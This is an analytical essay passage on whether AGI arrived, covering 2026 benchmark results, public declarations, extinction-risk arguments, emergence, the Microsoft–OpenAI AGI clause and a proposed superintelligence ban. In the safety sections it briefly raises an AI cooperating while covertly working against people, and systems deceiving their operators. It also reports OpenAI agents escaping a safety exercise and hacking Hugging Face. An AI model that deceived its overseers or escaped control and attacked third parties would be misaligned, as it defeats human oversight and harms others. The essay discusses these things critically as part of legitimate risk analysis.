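| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning is the most awkward result for the essay, because the essay's central claim was competence at novel tasks, and this category covers new problems that a person can't solve from habit. GPT-4 earned no points on these tests, but that doesn't mean it never solved a new problem.

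The total depends on the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How the objections have fared since

Models' successes in 2026 can show whether the failures that Marcus and Davis listed were lasting, and whether they were right to suspect that AGI was "at least a few paradigm shifts away". But they can't show that the models of 2023 met the older definitions, because those were different systems.

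The arithmetic objection no longer holds. GPT-5 already earned full marks in mathematics, a category that includes arithmetic. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that software can check and verified it.

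That proof also bears on several other objections. Nobody had published a solution before, so this model is hard to describe as limited to tasks that people had already demonstrated online, at least in mathematics. A computer checked each step, so the proof didn't need a charitable reader to make sense of it. Astra's part in the work is also close to the last task in Marcus's bet, though he specified arbitrary proofs from the literature.

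The most relevant evidence on planning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a route to that goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

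The difference comes from the harness, the software around the model. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, an adapter for OpenAI's models, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at above 97%. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so planning in them is much tidier than most planning people do.

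Astra's notes also complicate the old argument about symbols. During the games it invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The shorthand supports his view that such models help, but it gives less support to the idea that engineers must build the machinery for them, because Astra may have learned the habit in training. As Marcus complained, outsiders know little about how the system works.

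Factual writing has improved less. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a 51% hallucination rate for Astra on its knowledge benchmark, down from 92%. OpenAI reported 4.2% on an internal benchmark, but two Stanford researchers found that the company had published barely any details of that test. Marcus and Davis's complaint about invented facts therefore still applies, though less strongly than in 2023.

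### Reliability, memory and the physical world

Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to a human's, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. TNW reports that Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. It also scored lower in Artificial Analysis's tests of banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts. An employer who relied on the old model for one of those jobs would have to test the new one too.

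A small error rate matters more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete five steps without a mistake about 86% of the time ($0.97^5 \approx 0.86$) and fifty steps only about 22%. Real errors aren't independent, and a good system catches some of its own, but this compounding explains how one person can find a model astonishing in a demonstration while another finds it unfit for a job.

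Long-term memory is a clearer gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new information, and Agüera y Arcas himself regards the problem as unsolved. Even short-term continuity matters a lot, since Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes than when its reasoning was preserved during a game. Learning a job over several months is much harder than keeping that reasoning available.

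Marcus and Davis argued in 2023 that if these models were really AGI, people would use them for everything, including robotics, where researchers mostly used other methods. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had mentioned that some systems worked with a robot's sensors and motors but, as Bender objected, they didn't say how well. How much this matters depends on how AGI is defined. One of Marcus's tests is whether a model can cook in a stranger's kitchen, whereas the Levels of AGI leave out physical tasks.

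Some of the people who first promoted the term AGI still wouldn't apply it to current systems, for other reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Speed is a poor reason to deny intelligence, and very few people could match Astra across all the subjects it covers. Bach's standard is more demanding than most of the older definitions, which don't limit how much a system may read.

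### The declarations of September 2026

At a press briefing before Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men had an interest in saying so, since Brockman was launching a product and OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

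The AGI Society, a research association, noted that neither of them had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had at least given a definition, under which AGI had already existed for three years.

The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and stressed that none of these is generally accepted. Astra's scores were uneven, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had not been tested directly on some of the proposed abilities. The society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model had found. Marcus had similarly insisted that a single system must pass his tests.

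ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh said he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

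Marcus thought Astra was impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He also wanted to see it attempt ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in 2024. Under their rule, succeeding at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew on launch day, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

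## What the claim changes in debates about AI safety

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote only briefly about danger. They granted that AGI "poses significant risks" and wanted people to discuss whom it benefits, whom it harms and how to share the gains fairly, instead of denying that AGI exists. They didn't mention human extinction, but two of their other remarks bear on such larger fears. They treated superintelligence as a separate project, and they argued that abilities grow smoothly as models get bigger, which makes it doubtful that superhuman abilities could suddenly "emerge".

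### The July 2023 essay on extinction

Three months earlier, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) had responded to a statement from the Center for AI Safety. The statement, signed by many leading researchers, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and his co-authors accepted that a superintelligent AI could in principle wipe out humanity, but thought this too unlikely to rank with those other priorities.

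They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its climate or habitat, and that AI does none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, materials and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. To do without humans, it would need a fully automated economy, including mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. Each step towards that economy would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Another checkpoint would be autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous even if a fairly stupid AI controlled them.

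They also compared the case for focusing on extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable that loss is. They argued that this focus would take attention away from surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs, because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems. Limits on releasing models openly, for example, might help prevent a runaway AI but make it harder to keep the industry transparent and competitive.

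There are good replies to much of this. An AI that needs people today may not need them later, and until then it could cooperate while working against them, so its good behaviour would reveal little about its aims. Competing companies and countries also have reasons to hand over more and more infrastructure to AI, and might not stop at any checkpoint. Research into how models work inside would help with both misinformation and loss of control. The comparison with Pascal's wager assumes that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, which is the point in dispute, and someone who puts it at 5% can think the risk important without assuming an infinite loss.

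None of these arguments depends on whether the chatbots of 2023 were AGI. Agüera y Arcas could say without contradiction that AGI had arrived and that extinction was a distant worry, because the danger he discounted would come from superintelligence with control over the physical economy.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

The essay's doubt about emergence comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that certain abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly once models reached some size. This worried people who study safety, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests.

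Errors compound across the digits of an answer as they do across the steps of a task. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $L$ digits right with probability $p^L$. The figures below illustrate this formula and are not measurements of a model.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 5 right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
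|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 90% |

If the model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its score will leap from 3% to 59% on a test that accepts only perfect five-digit answers, but rise more steadily, from 50% to 90%, on one that gives partial credit. Real digits aren't independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but they found much the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On multiplication and addition problems, the jumps became smooth curves once they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they set many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of marking.

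Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps put this particular worry to bed. But the same formula gives a reason for concern. The last column of the table shows that a job of 100 steps, all of which must succeed, goes from a 37% chance of success to 90% when accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops this point. The number of steps a model can complete with even odds is

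$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and about 693 at $p = 0.999$. The experiments in the same paper show that real models' accuracy changes over a long task, so the formula is only a guide. Still, a fraudster or a hacker usually needs the whole job to work, and gets no partial credit. Progress that looks smooth on a graph of digits can therefore produce an abrupt change in what people can do with a model.

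Later researchers have also questioned whether scoring methods explain all the jumps. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that partial credit can make a model look better than it is. If the right sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also cite tasks, including French-to-English translation, where jumps remained under smoother scoring. But they also describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks.

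*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training starts from random numbers, and near a certain model size, some runs learn a skill while others that differ only in those numbers fail almost completely. As models grow, the share of successful runs rises smoothly, but performance in any single run may still jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to the course of training. In small models, skills appeared abruptly and unpredictably when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for the task.

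The essay went too far in concluding from smooth averages that abilities do not appear suddenly. A company usually trains its largest model only once, and that run may not follow an average taken over hundreds. The most useful lesson for safety from Schaeffer and his co-authors' work is probably that testers who give partial credit and ask many questions can often see an ability coming, when testers who wait for complete success may not see it until it arrives.

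### Two inferences from "AGI is here"

Even if AGI arrived in 2023 and no catastrophe followed, that would not show that the warnings were wrong, because the prominent ones were not about generality alone. The Center for AI Safety's statement didn't mention AGI, and Richards and his co-authors took the statement to be about superintelligence.

In the Levels of AGI paper, Morris and colleagues expected many concerns about existential risk to arise at their two highest levels of performance, where a system could outdo its human operators across a broad range of tasks and perhaps deceive them. A separate scale of autonomy ran from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and they associated misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) mainly with the agent. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar threshold in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*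 (2025), which planned for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues had put ChatGPT three levels below that in 2023.

The years since 2023 are evidence against the view that breadth alone would be catastrophic, but they provide very little evidence about systems that combine breadth with expert skill and freedom to act. Because the essay's definition requires neither expert skill nor freedom to act, no one can use it to show that systems with both are safe.

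The opposite inference, that the arrival of AGI proves an emergency, fails for the same reason. Calling a model AGI does not make it more dangerous. Evidence of an emergency has to cover what a system can do, what it has access to and whether people can stop it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm they did does not depend on an agreed definition of AGI.

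### The AGI clause

The definition of AGI mattered a great deal to Microsoft and OpenAI for several years. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement limited Microsoft's commercial rights to technology that came before AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

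Under this test, a system that sold enough advertising might qualify as AGI even if it were much less capable than one that discovered cures for diseases and gave them away, which wouldn't qualify. The test did have the advantage that accountants could apply it. If the companies had used Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition instead, Microsoft's rights would have been in question as soon as the agreement was signed.

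In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. The payments now continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer applied. If they are right, Brockman could talk of an "AGI era" that September without affecting these payments.

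### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much broader than the usual meaning because it includes systems that only equal people, so the ban would have covered AGI under several of the older definitions.

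The version they introduced later that month had a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system would now have to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, though the alternative test about destroying or disempowering humanity remained. The difference between equalling and beating human performance could therefore determine whether an engineer faces up to 20 years in prison.

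The bill also relies on measures that don't require deciding whether a system is intelligent. It would pause work on systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations until a new federal department had set rules, and it would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors had said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is fair if the sponsors want to stop only future systems, but less so if they think current ones are too dangerous.

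Positions on the bill don't follow from positions on whether AGI exists. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written the day the bill was announced, Marcus (2026) said that a permanent, unilateral ban went too far but that a pause of some years might be necessary. He wants a federal AI agency even though he denies that AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas thinks it has arrived, and in 2023 he argued against making the risk of extinction a priority.

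### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 leading AI companies began to discuss numerical limits. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure.

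Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from tests on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between.

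A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

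Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company measures the loss on its own code, so outsiders can't compare the scores. He also argued that a cap on this measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and he thought this might be more dangerous. He pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability because of the later training.

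Research on emergence gives each side some support. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which models improved abruptly at certain tasks once their loss fell below a critical value, the kind of threshold a regulator would want as a warning sign. They also describe two models with the same perplexity but very different abilities. Perplexity is much easier to measure than AGI, but a limit based on it alone would miss the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Altman and Brockman had also named nobody to check the companies' numbers. Kaplan's suggestion of placing outside evaluators inside the companies would address this.

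### Whether AGI is a useful milestone

Some researchers would stop treating AGI as a milestone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argued that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses take years to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. A declaration of AGI is therefore no guide to what a company or government should do. The argument is persuasive about the economy but less so about hacking or sabotage, where one capable system can do damage long before most businesses have adopted it.

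Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), objected that the term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they don't, and asked them to state specific aims instead. Bender and Hanna went further that year, charging that talk of AGI helps companies avoid accountability for what their products do now. That charge fits Agüera y Arcas and Norvig poorly, because they said AGI already exists and asked about present harms. It better fits an executive who uses the term to launch a product without defining it.

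There is still a case for keeping the term "AGI". Shah and colleagues used a defined level of AGI to plan safeguards before such systems existed, which is hard to do without a name for them. Generality also makes testing harder, even at modest levels of skill. Doctors could test MYCIN on cases of infection because it did nothing else. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of a chatbot, so its makers can't establish that it is safe by checking a fixed set of uses. "General-purpose AI" would convey this just as well and start fewer arguments, though anyone writing a safety rule would still have to specify how capable and how autonomous a system must be before the rule applies.
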